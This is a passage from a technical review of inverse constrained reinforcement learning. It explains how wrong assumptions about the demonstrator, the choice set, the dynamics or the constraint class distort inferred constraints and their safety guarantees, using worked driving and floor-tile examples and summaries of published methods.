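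The same mechanism can hide a constraint. Suppose the short route is forbidden and worth 2 units more to the driver, but the learner thinks it is worth 3 units less. The learner then expects to see the short route on only 5% of trips if it is allowed, so 20 trips without it favour a ban by only 2.6 to 1. With a prior of 10 to 1 against a ban, the learner still thinks the route is probably allowed. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed the ban on a diagonal move for a similar reason, although it was correct to predict that the move would be rare even if allowed.

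The hidden ban does little harm as long as the agent keeps the mistaken reward, because the agent has no reason to take the short route. If someone later corrects the reward without repeating the constraint inference, the agent will have a good reason to use the banned road, which it wrongly believes is open.

### Errors about how the demonstrator chooses

Most of the theory about such errors concerns learners that infer rewards. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a real demonstrator can differ from the assumed one before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They assume unlimited data, so the learner finds a reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy (the probabilities with which it picks actions in each state) under the assumed model. Their weaker standard for reliability requires the inferred reward to have the same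 optimal policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

Their results cover three common models of a demonstrator. The first always acts optimally. The second is Boltzmann-rational, so it picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's long-run value. The third maximises causal entropy, so it balances reward against keeping its future actions random.

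| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the ranking of policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking is not recoverable even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any real demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong temperature β |
| Causal-entropy maximising | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

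None of the three is robust to wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor (which sets how much less later rewards count), except in degenerate cases such as an environment where actions have no effect. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

In their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) state that they do not consider environments with constraints. The theorems therefore don't automatically apply to constraint learners, and the table makes these learners look somewhat more robust than they are. The maximum-entropy formula that Scobee and Sastry use corresponds most closely to the last row, where the only harmless error is a wrong weight on randomness, but that error is not harmless for constraint inference.

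Suppose a detour is legal but worth 2 units less than the usual road. The learner assumes β = 0.5 and expects the detour on 27% of trips. The real driver pursues reward more closely, with β = 3, and takes it on about 0.25% of trips. There is a 95% chance that twenty trips include no detour, and that result favours "the detour is forbidden" by about 530 to 1. A reward learner with the same data would conclude that the detour is worth 12 units less, six times the true difference, but would still rank the routes correctly. The constraint learner takes the reward as fixed, so it can only explain the missing detours with a ban.

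Hard constraints have one advantage over rewards. If the class contains the true constraint and the demonstrators eventually do everything they are allowed to do, the learner will reject every false ban, even if the reward or β is badly wrong. Until a demonstrator does what a false ban forbids, though, the error in p affects how strongly the learner believes in that ban.

A small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this for the worst case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model of the human and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, but for whom the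 squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible value. The proof constructs this demonstrator by altering the policy only at the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice, and their results for the average case are more hopeful.

Their average-case result requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of the policy's probabilities curves downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

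(2/c) × the average divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour,

where the average runs over the states that the real demonstrator visits. Under this assumption, a better model of the human guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

A soft penalty enters the likelihood in the same way as a reward parameter, so a bound of this kind could hold for it when the assumption does. A hard limit violates the assumption. For example, the log-likelihood of the earlier speed limit, −log v per trip, curves upwards instead of downwards. The paper's positive result therefore gives no guarantee for hard constraints.

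### Options the demonstrator never considered

In the examples above, the driver knew about both routes. A driver who has never heard of the short one takes the long one on every trip, and each trip multiplies the learner's odds in favour of a ban by 8.4. Because the driver never takes the short route, the learner stays wrong however many trips it sees.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study reward learning when the robot is wrong about the choice set, the options the human was really choosing among. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

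They simulated this in four gridworlds (small maps divided into squares) with patches of lava, drawing the human's and the robot's choice sets at random. The effect depended on how the two sets differed:

- If the robot's set was too small but both sets contained the best option, the robot tended to be overconfident. If it was too large, the robot tended to be underconfident, by exactly mirrored amounts.
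- The median loss in performance was zero for every kind of mismatch. For pairs of sets drawn symmetrically, where the human would make the same choice from either, they proved that the expected loss is zero too.
- The losses were by far the largest when only the robot's set contained the best option and the human's set also contained options missing from the robot's. The average loss was then 2.06 and the largest 24.7, against 0.23 and 1.6 when the robot's set contained everything in the human's set plus the best option.

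The last case is so bad because the human's choice can be the worst of the options the robot thinks were available. In one of their examples, the human could choose only between two poor paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot believed that shorter paths with less lava had been available, so it inferred that the human wanted long paths through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large assumed choice set, since larger sets were linked to milder errors in their simulations. This advice can backfire for a constraint learner, which has to infer which options were closed to the demonstrator. An option that the demonstrator didn't know about looks the same in the data as a forbidden one, so each such option that a designer adds to the model is one more that the learner may mistake for forbidden.

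### Wrong dynamics

Suppose the short route climbs a steep hill and the driver's old van can't get up it. If the learner's simulator contains a stronger van, the learner predicts 88% use of the route, observes none, and infers a ban. This does no harm while the agent drives the same old van, but a fleet with new vans would needlessly avoid the road. If the simulator's van is too weak instead, the learner expects no trips over the hill whether or not there is a ban. It therefore can't detect a real ban, and an agent with a stronger van may break it.

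Hong and colleagues offer some reassurance about errors of this kind in reward learning. They prove that if the demonstrator and the learner believe in different dynamics, the divergence between real and assumed behaviour is at most

2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, γ the discount factor, and Δ the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, summed over next states. The bound is proportional to Δ, but the constant is large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1,000 × Δ. If a demonstrator thinks the chance of slipping is 20% when it is 30%, Δ can be 0.2, and the bound then allows a divergence of up to 200. The divergence between the driver's real 5% use of the short route and the predicted 88% is only about 1.8.

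Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. In three gridworlds, they simulated people who underestimated the 30% chance that a commanded move would go astray. In a lunar-landing game, they simulated pilots with a wrong idea of the engine's power. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the size of the mistake. They also trained a policy to imitate ten human players of the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model got closer to the human one.

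This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, whose theorem requires *exactly* the same optimal policies. They say that nearly correct dynamics will presumably give nearly correct results. But the experiments concern rewards, where a small error can stay small. A hard ban is either there or not, and because the odds multiply with each demonstration, a moderate error in p can make the learner certain of a ban.

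Demonstrations under several dynamics can help. An expert's behaviour in one environment only partly reveals the reward, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environment for each new demonstration based on how much that demonstration is expected to reveal. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. If the assumed temperature is wrong, however, a further error remains, in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is. The paper doesn't study constraints, but the same idea would help with the van. Lending the driver a stronger van for a month would show whether the hill or a ban kept the old one off the road.

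### Learning constraints when the reward or the dynamics are uncertain

Some methods for learning constraints address these errors. Several of them use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. If a hiker's path bends around a patch of ground, and shifting the path slightly towards the patch would shorten the walk, something must be preventing the shift. The KKT conditions express this as a balance between the pull of the cost and the push of the constraints, where only constraints that the path touches can push. The learner searches for constraints that produce this balance in every demonstration. If the hiker was walking in the shade, but the assumed cost includes only distance, the learner has to infer an obstacle that does not exist to restore the balance.

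Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, infer unknown parameters of the cost function together with the constraint. They also require only local optimality, meaning that no small permitted change to the demonstration would have improved it. A learner that can adjust the weight on shade no longer needs the imaginary obstacle to explain the demonstration. However, more constraints are then consistent with the same demonstrations, so the learner can be sure of fewer forbidden places. If the chosen family of cost functions has no term for shade, the method has the same difficulty as before, except that the feature is missing from the cost instead of the constraint.

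*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents Counterfactual KKT, a method for unknown dynamics. It first trains a neural network on the expert's recorded transitions to predict the next state. If the designer knows the form of the constraint, the method then searches for the parameters that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions under the learned dynamics.

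They tested this version with one expert trajectory per simulated robot. It recovered an obstacle's squared radius of 64 exactly for a quadcopter, and estimated 0.048 instead of 0.04 for a swimming robot. Two walking robots had to stay above x = −3. The method estimated this limit as −2.98 for one robot but −2.05 for the other, a four-legged "ant", which wrongly ruled out almost a full unit of permitted ground. Zhang and colleagues connect the ant's error to its demonstrations, which fit the optimality conditions less well. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, was too strict for the first walking robot (−1.23) and too loose for the ant (−3.99). The candidates in all these tests included the true rule, so a wrong constraint class can't explain the errors.

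They also analyse how sensitive this version is to wrong dynamics. Under some regularity conditions, a small change in the weights of the dynamics network changes the recovered constraint parameters by at most a constant times the size of that change, plus a term that shrinks with its square. The constant can be large, and the result does not cover networks far from the real dynamics or constraints whose form is unknown.

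If the constraint's form isn't known, a second network represents it. The method takes stretches of 24 consecutive expert steps, adds random noise to the actions, and predicts the outcomes with the learned dynamics. It keeps the variations that would have earned more than the expert's actions, including an estimate of the reward still to come, and trains the constraint network to mark them as unsafe. A lemma justifies this by showing that if the expert is globally optimal, and the reward, the dynamics and the estimate of future reward are all exact, then any variation that earns more than the expert must break the constraint somewhere.

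The lemma is the purest form of the inference this section discusses, and each of its premises can fail. If the expert overlooked a legal shortcut, the method labels the shortcut unsafe. Zhang and colleagues checked how often this happens by comparing the variations with the true constraints in five simulated tasks, and at least 92% of the selected variations did contain a violation. However, the robots' rewards were known exactly, and the experts were trained policies, which are much closer to the lemma's assumptions than human drivers are.

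The constraint network also needs the expert data to keep it from rejecting too many transitions. When trained on the variations alone, it rejected every transition in a separate set of recordings, including many safe ones. When training also included the KKT terms on the expert's own transitions, its rejection rate was much closer to the true one. Policies trained with the resulting constraints violated the true constraints 35% to 97% less often than policies trained with ICSDICE's.

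A further experiment measured the effect of an imperfect reward by replacing the exact reward with a neural network. One network was trained only to predict the reward, and a second was also trained to match how the reward changes with small changes in state and action. The table gives the average number of steps in a 1,000-step run that broke the true constraint.

| Simulated robot and its constraint | Exact reward | Learned reward | Learned reward with matched slopes |
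|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint movement | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, speed | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

With the plain learned reward, violations rose in all five tasks, nearly sixfold for the ant's joints. A network can predict the reward's value well and still get its slopes wrong, and the KKT conditions depend on the slopes. Matching the slopes helped in every task, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method can remain effective with a learned reward if the reward's local structure is right. Three of the five tasks still had more violations than with the exact reward, but the results varied a lot between runs. Matching the slopes requires the true reward's slopes as training data, which a designer who doesn't know the reward wouldn't have.

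## Safety guarantees and confidence levels that hold only if the class is right

Some constraint-learning methods mark places as "guaranteed safe". Others take a confidence level from the user and return a constraint that should be strict enough with that confidence. Both kinds only compare the candidates in the class with one another, so their guarantees can be badly wrong if the true constraint is not among them, which a user could easily overlook.

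### How cheaper trajectories reveal what is forbidden

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, give non-probabilistic guarantees. They assume the demonstrator minimises a known cost, such as path length, while respecting a constraint the learner doesn't know. As in Zhang and colleagues' lemma, any physically possible trajectory with the same start and goal but a lower cost must break the constraint somewhere.

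The algorithm uses hit-and-run sampling to collect many trajectories that cost less than the demonstration. It starts with one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction in which to change the controls, moves a random distance without leaving the set of lower-cost trajectories, and repeats. In the long run this samples the set evenly. It needs a simulator but no equations for the dynamics. If the demonstrator's cost may be up to 10% above the minimum, the algorithm uses only trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1.1.

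A long shortcut does little to narrow down the constraint, because any of its states could be the forbidden one. The algorithm therefore also looks for shortcuts within short stretches of each demonstration, which is valid if every stretch of an optimal trajectory is itself optimal.

The learner then searches for parameters θ, such as the corners of a box, that satisfy two conditions:

- Every state on every demonstration is safe under θ.
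- Every sampled cheaper trajectory has at least one state that is unsafe under θ.

Usually many values of θ satisfy both. A state is "guaranteed safe" if it is safe under all of them, and "guaranteed unsafe" if it is unsafe under all of them. To check a state, the algorithm requires it to be unsafe and runs the solver again. If there is no solution, the state is guaranteed safe. The algorithm then requires the state to be safe instead, and if there is no solution, the state is guaranteed unsafe. If both searches find a solution, the algorithm returns "unsure".

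A small example shows how far these guarantees extend. A robot moves on a floor with 20 columns and 10 rows of tiles. It can step to any of the eight neighbouring tiles, and a diagonal step has length 1.41 while any other step has length 1. Tiles (3, 3) and (7, 7), written as (column, row), are wet. One demonstrator goes from (2, 4) to (4, 2) and avoids the first wet tile by stepping on (2, 3) and (3, 2), a route of length 3.41. The only shorter route is the diagonal through (3, 3), so (3, 3) must be forbidden. A second demonstrator goes from (6, 8) to (8, 6) and avoids (7, 7) by stepping on (7, 8) and (8, 7).

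Suppose each candidate forbids a single rectangle. The rectangle has to contain both wet tiles, so it contains the whole 5-by-5 square between them. It can't be larger, because the demonstrators stepped on tiles just outside each of the square's four sides. Only one candidate fits, so two demonstrations that touched eight tiles produce a guarantee that 25 of the floor's 200 tiles are unsafe and the other 175 are safe. But 23 of the 25 "unsafe" tiles are dry. If there is a third wet tile at (15, 5), where neither demonstrator had any reason to go, it is among the 175 "safe" tiles.

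### Three theorems about the number of boxes

Chou and colleagues show in their first theorem that if the parameterization is exactly right, every guaranteed safe state is truly safe and every guaranteed unsafe state is truly unsafe. The estimates are then conservative, meaning that each lies inside the corresponding true set. The demonstrations never enter the true unsafe set and every lower-cost trajectory does, so the true θ satisfies both conditions. The true constraint is therefore one of the candidates, and whatever all the candidates agree on must be true.

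This proof also assumes that the cost is known and the demonstrator is near-optimal. If the demonstrator overlooks a legal shortcut, the true θ fails the second condition and is no longer a candidate.

The second theorem extends the guarantee to a class with more boxes than necessary. The true constraint is still in the class, because the extra boxes can be empty.

According to the third theorem, the guarantee can fail in both directions if the class allows too few boxes. Chou and colleagues prove this with a counterexample like the floor above, where the class allows one box but the true unsafe region needs at least two. If the demonstrations show that two distant points are unsafe, the learner labels the whole box between them as guaranteed unsafe, including the parts that are safe.

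A designer who doesn't know how many boxes are necessary can use the growing procedure, which starts with one box and adds another until the boxes can fit the data. The result is the smallest number of boxes that fits. The true constraint also fits the data, so the procedure never uses more boxes than the true constraint needs, but it can use too few. On the floor, it stops at one rectangle, although the three wet tiles need three.

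No finite set of demonstrations can show that there are enough boxes to represent the true constraint. There could always be another small forbidden patch that no demonstrator visited or would have benefited from crossing, and the demonstrators would have behaved the same way with or without it. Demonstrations that covered the entire space would show whether there are enough boxes, but the learner would then have no need to extrapolate.

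More demonstrations can correct one error and leave another. Suppose a third demonstrator walks straight up column 5, through the middle of the square. A single rectangle no longer fits, so the procedure moves to two, and the visited tiles in column 5 become guaranteed safe. But the procedure still labels the wet tile at (15, 5) as guaranteed safe. Each of the two rectangles now has to contain one of the known wet tiles, and any rectangle containing both one of those tiles and (15, 5) would also cover a tile that a demonstrator stepped on.

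According to the positive half of the third theorem, every box found by the growing procedure overlaps the true unsafe region. In the proof, Chou and colleagues remove a box that does not overlap it and argue that the remaining boxes would still fit the data, contradicting the procedure's finding that fewer boxes would not fit. But the argument seems to miss a case. If a shortcut crosses one wet tile and one dry tile that nobody has stepped on, a box over only the dry tile satisfies the conditions, and removing it leaves the shortcut unexplained.

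### The price of allowing too many boxes

Chou and colleagues note that a designer can avoid the problem by allowing a generous number of boxes. The second theorem then applies, but they warn that the guaranteed sets may be small. The guaranteed safe set can lose almost everything, because a spare box can be tiny and sit on any place that nobody visited, so no unvisited place is guaranteed safe. The table shows the result for the floor after the first two demonstrations.

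| Rectangles allowed | Guaranteed unsafe | Guaranteed safe | Unsure | Wrong guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 175 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 or more | 2 | 8 | 190 | 0 |

If the floor may have one more forbidden rectangle than the data require, the learner can guarantee the safety of only the eight tiles that demonstrators stepped on. The guarantees for the other 167 "safe" tiles in the first row all relied on the assumption that there are no extra rectangles. The designer has to confirm that assumption from another source, such as a building plan.

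Adding boxes also doesn't help when a feature is missing. The method needs a known function that converts each trajectory into the quantities on which the constraint depends, and all the boxes lie in the space of those quantities. A learner that measures only speed cannot forbid 45 km/h in the rain while allowing it in dry weather, however many boxes it uses.

The method's behavior in such a case depends on a detail of the implementation. Suppose the driver from the earlier example always drives at the limit. The wet trips at 30 km/h imply that 45 is forbidden, because driving at 45 would have been quicker, but the dry trips at 50 pass through 45 and show that it is allowed. No θ satisfies both conditions, so the solver fails, which at least warns the designer. For imperfect demonstrators, however, Chou and colleagues suggest slack variables, which let the solver ignore some of the trajectories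 that outperform the demonstrations, but as few as possible. With slack, the solver would ignore the evidence from the wet trips and return a limit of 50.

### A U-shape and a diagonal bar

In one of two tests in the plane, Chou and colleagues applied the growing procedure to a U-shaped forbidden region that takes three boxes to represent. After the second of six demonstrations, the procedure was using two boxes, which covered ground outside the U, and its guarantees became less accurate. The third demonstration forced it to add a third box, and the error disappeared.

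At the same step, the guarantees covered a smaller share of the true regions, because three boxes can fit the data in more ways than two. The guarantees had been stronger when the learner was wrong, so someone watching only the size of the guaranteed regions would have seen the correction as a setback.

These six demonstrations were chosen to be informative. With 35 demonstrations between random starts and goals, accuracy was about as high, but the method needed more demonstrations to learn the forbidden region because many never came near it.

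The second shape was a diagonal bar, which no finite number of upright boxes can represent exactly. The procedure used 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes after one, two, three and four demonstrations. The fourth demonstration added no boxes, even though six cannot represent the bar exactly. The learned region still resembled the bar well. A neural network trained on the same trajectories was about as accurate here, and the researchers explain that boxes introduce a bias that the network doesn't have.

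The remaining experiments used constraints that were single boxes, and the learner was given this information. They included limits on a robot arm's position and angle, a quadrotor's rotation rates, and the position of a block that a robot was pushing. When the demonstrations were optimal, every guarantee for the arm and the quadrotor was correct, as the first theorem predicts.

The researchers also recorded a person giving five demonstrations for the arm in virtual reality. From these, the learner marked slightly too much as unsafe, partly because nobody knew exactly how far the person was from optimal. So even with the right class, a wrong assumption about the demonstrator produced some false guarantees.

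### Choosing a confidence level

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level λ, such as 90%. The method aims to return a constraint that, with that confidence, is at least as strict as the true one.

The method works with φ(τ), the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory τ to be safe. This fraction is unknown, so the method models it with a Beta distribution with parameters α₁ and α₂, a standard choice for proportions. One can read α₁ − 1 as the number of examples that suggest τ is safe, and α₂ − 1 as the number that suggest it isn't. A neural network compares τ with each expert trajectory, and each comparison adds a fraction of an example to each count.

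The learner then replaces φ in the maximum-entropy likelihood with φ*, the value that φ exceeds with probability λ, which is the (1 − λ) quantile of the Beta distribution. Training alternates between the agent and the constraint, as in the method of Anwar and colleagues.

If there are n examples for τ and none against it, the quantile has a simple formula:

φ* = (1 − λ)^(1/(n+1))

At 90% confidence, this gives 0.81 after 10 demonstrations and 0.98 after 100. At 70% confidence, it gives 0.90 and 0.99. The constraint therefore starts strict and loosens as demonstrations accumulate, and it is stricter if the user asks for more confidence.

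The method also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. The user states how much reward the agent should earn. If an agent trained under the confidence-adjusted constraint earns less, there are too few demonstrations, and the user can either collect more or accept a lower λ.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two driving tasks based on recordings from German motorways, running each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the share of trajectories that violated the constraint fell below 30% for every robot except a pendulum on a cart. The pendulum was hard for every method they compared, perhaps partly because the noise they added to each step had a standard deviation of 0.2, more than ten times the size of the pendulum's limit of −0.015.

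A further test used a walking robot, 150 demonstrations and confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. As the level rose, violations fell and stayed within the rate each level allowed, but the reward also fell. With the level fixed at 80%, violations stayed below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward increased with the number of demonstrations.

### What the confidence level depends on

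These results show that the setting controls caution, but they are weaker evidence that a requested confidence of 70% gives a 70% probability in practice. The requested confidence is the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one, while the experiments measure how often the agent's trajectories break the true constraint. A learned constraint could be too loose in every run and still lead to few violations if the agent rarely entered the region that the constraint wrongly allowed. A direct test would count how many of the 50 runs produced a constraint that was strict enough.

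No theorem links the two quantities either. The Beta parameters come from a network trained to make the demonstrations likely, so the 90% describes the network's own distribution. Subramanian and colleagues list as limitations that the method cannot guarantee zero violations and that it assumes a known reward and infallible experts.

They don't list the inputs, which matter most if the class is wrong. Their tasks follow the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues, so the true constraint is always a simple limit that the network can express. The tests don't show what happens when the network can't express the true constraint.

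Suppose the driver's recordings include 500 dry trips at about 50 km/h, and the agent plans to drive at 50 in the rain. The network has no weather input, so the planned trip closely matches 500 expert ones. The formula gives φ* = 0.995 at 90% confidence, so the trip looks almost certainly acceptable. If the user raises the confidence level to 99.99%, φ* is still 0.98, and the agent will still speed in the rain.

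The test for sufficient demonstrations fails as well. With few recordings, the learned constraint is strict, so the agent drives slowly and the test indicates that more recordings are needed. Further recordings loosen the constraint until the agent earns enough reward to pass the test. On wet roads the learned constraint is too loose, and the more reward the agent gains from this error, the sooner the test is passed.

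Subramanian and colleagues suggest using the method to find a minimum gap between cars with 90% confidence. Even at that confidence level, the gap could be too short in heavy rain if the network has no information about the weather.

### Planning with a belief over constraints

Guaranteed safe regions can be too small to be useful even when the class is right. In a cluttered kitchen, few places are safe under every candidate constraint, so a robot restricted to them may have no path. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, let the robot take some risk and compute how large it is.

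The algorithm first finds every constraint in the class for which the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions, which describe how cost and constraints balance at an optimum. To do this, it repeatedly finds the largest box of parameter values that all fit the demonstrations and removes it from the search, until nothing is left. For constraints made of boxes, this provably ends after finitely many rounds and finds every value that fits.

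All values that fit the data have the same likelihood, so the posterior, or belief, is the prior restricted to those values. The probability that a plan is safe is the share of this belief on constraints that the plan satisfies. The robot can then look for the most efficient plan that is safe with at least, say, 95% probability, or for the safest plan. While moving, it updates the belief from its sensors and replans if necessary.

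The computed probability depends on the prior as well as the class. Suppose the demonstrations show that an obstacle stands on the ground and is between 2 and 8 metres high. With a flat prior over the height, flying over it at 5 metres is safe with probability 50%. Chou and colleagues also consider a prior that gives larger boxes more weight in proportion to their size, which would reduce the probability to 35% for the same demonstrations. Neither figure accounts for a possible second obstacle behind the first.

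In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size after a single demonstration. The researchers' method broke the constraints 0.54 times per run on average, compared with 1.30 times for a method that sampled possible constraints and tried to satisfy them all, and 9.10 times for an optimistic planner that avoided only states guaranteed to be unsafe.

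In a maze with 30 unknown parameters, the planner's average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that stayed within guaranteed safe regions. But in both experiments, the researchers drew the "true" constraints from the learner's own belief. The belief was therefore correct by construction, and the tests show only that the planner uses a correct belief well.

In a third experiment, the class was wrong. A simulated robot arm had to reach from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations had partly revealed the shelf, and the class contained one box. The arm planned a path around the uncertain part of the shelf and hit an object on the lower shelf that the belief didn't include.

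The force on the arm's joints showed that some point on its end had made contact, but not which one. No single box was consistent with both the demonstrations and the contact, so the algorithm switched to two boxes and updated its belief, and the arm reached the goal. The joints turned through 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 without the demonstrations and the box-shaped candidates.

Chou and colleagues conclude that their method can detect when its representation of the constraint is insufficient. It did so here, but only after a collision. A slow arm touching a shelf is acceptable, but hitting a pedestrian is not an acceptable way to discover that a car's rules are incomplete. The discovery also depended on an observation that contradicted every candidate. If a car speeds in the rain and nobody stops it, there is no such observation, and the belief would not change.

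### When several networks agree

Neural networks have no list of candidates to check, so researchers estimate their uncertainty from how much different networks disagree. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, often from different random starting weights. Dropout takes less compute and switches off random units, so one network acts like many slightly different ones. With either method, if the networks disagree about whether a trajectory is allowed, the learner treats its answer as uncertain.

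Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use dropout to measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from limited data. Let p_m be the probability that version m of the network gives to "this trajectory is allowed", and let H be entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50% chance and 0 for a certain outcome. The epistemic uncertainty is then

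H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m)

If one version gives a probability of 99% and another gives 1%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each version's own entropy is 0.08 bits. The difference is 0.92 bits, close to the maximum. If both give 99%, the difference is zero. It is also zero if both give 50%, because the measure counts that uncertainty as randomness in the world, which more data would not remove.

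This measure responds to the amount of data, as it should. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) presents a method that adjusts the dropout rate automatically. In an experiment with a pole balanced on a moving cart, both the rate and the epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics fell as the agent collected more data.

When a feature is missing, the networks make the same error instead of disagreeing. If none of them receives the weather as an input, each must give the same answer for 45 km/h in the rain as in the dry. They all train on the same recordings with the same objective, so with enough data they approach the same function of speed, whatever their starting weights. The recordings contain many dry trips at 45 km/h, so all the networks learn to allow that speed, even in the rain.

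An exact identity shows how much disagreement can reveal. If f_m is the estimate from network m, f̄ is the average estimate and y is the truth, then

average of (f_m − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f_m − f̄)²

Disagreement measures only the last term. Suppose the networks' estimates of the speed limit average 50 km/h, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a wet road, where the limit is 30, the shared error contributes 400 to the sum and the disagreement contributes 0.01. Adding networks to the ensemble makes the estimate of the 0.01 more precise but doesn't change the 400. A Gaussian process, another model with built-in uncertainty, makes the same error if it has the same inputs.

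Making the networks more varied doesn't solve the problem if they all have the same restriction. In the earlier carpet example, with its limit of three tiles per run, a hundred networks that each evaluate single steps would all classify a run over ten tiles as acceptable.

Disagreement among the networks is useful for trajectories unlike any in the data. If nobody has ever driven at 80 km/h, the recordings don't determine the networks' outputs at that speed, and those outputs may differ widely. The survey by Liu and colleagues likewise describes epistemic uncertainty as arising when a model judges state-action pairs outside its training data. No driver ever drove at 45 km/h in the rain, so that case is also outside the data, but its inputs look the same as those of hundreds of recorded trips, and nothing in them marks it as unfamiliar.

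Xu and Liu also try to reduce epistemic uncertainty by generating artificial data. They train one generative model on the recorded expert trajectories and another on the agent's own trajectories, then add the output of both to the training set. In environments with random outcomes, their full method earned more reward without violations and broke the constraints less often than earlier methods. The generated trajectories can fill gaps between recorded ones, but they have the same inputs as the recordings. For the driver, every artificial trip would include speed but not weather, so the extra data could only make the networks agree more closely on 50 km/h.

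## Tests for whether any candidate constraint fits

The driver's recordings contain plenty of evidence against a single limit of 50 km/h. The posterior doesn't show this evidence because it only ranks the candidates against each other. To find out whether the best candidate fits, a designer has to compare its predictions with what the demonstrators did.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real demonstrations with simulated ones. The designer draws a candidate from the posterior, simulates as many demonstrations as there are real ones, and reduces the simulated set to one number, the test statistic. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the statistic varies when the model is right. If its value for the real demonstrations lies far outside that range, something in the model is wrong.

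For the driver, a good statistic is the share of trips below 30 km/h. The fitted model has a limit of about 50 and treats all permitted speeds as equally likely, so it predicts 60%. Actually, all of the wet trips and 60% of the dry ones are below 30. If half the trips are wet, the recorded share is 80%. With 100 trips, the model's share has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, so 80% is about 4 standard deviations too high. A driver who really had one limit of 50 would produce a share at least that high about once in 60,000 sets of 100 trips.

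The signal is weaker when rain is rarer. If a share w of the trips is wet, the excess is 0.4w, and it takes about 6/w² trips for the excess to reach 2 standard deviations.

| Wet trips | Predicted share below 30 km/h | Recorded share | Trips needed for a 2-sigma signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 24 |
| 10% | 60% | 64% | 600 |
| 1% | 60% | 60.4% | 60,000 |

These figures are averages, and the signal falls short of 2 standard deviations by chance about half the time. The designer needs about 1,200 trips for an 80% chance of reaching that level when a tenth of the trips are wet, but the posterior is within a few per cent of its final value after 100.

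The choice of statistic matters a lot. The highest recorded speed is useless for testing a speed limit, although it looks like the natural choice, because the posterior depends on the data only through that speed, m, and the number of trips, n. Under a limit v, all n simulated trips stay below m with probability (m/v)ⁿ. Averaging this over the posterior gives (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is close to one half. So the highest simulated speed exceeds the highest real one about half the time whatever the driver did, and the check always passes.

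Average speed works better as a test. The model predicts 25 km/h, but if half the trips are wet, the real average is 20 km/h, which is 3.5 standard deviations below the prediction after 100 trips. If a tenth are wet, a difference of 2 standard deviations takes about 830 trips instead of 600.

The share below 30 does best here partly because 30 happens to be the wet limit, which the designer doesn't know. The designer can instead use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, over all speeds, between the recorded and predicted shares of trips below that speed. It detects the gap at 30 without the designer having to choose that speed. But the gap must be larger to be significant, because chance can produce a gap at any speed. With a tenth of the trips wet, it reaches the usual 5% threshold only at about 1,150 trips.

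For a robot, useful statistics might include how often it passes close to the inferred boundary, or how much longer its paths are than the inferred constraint requires. As with the share below 30, the learner cannot match these statistics simply by moving the constraint.

### Testing on demonstrations the learner has not seen

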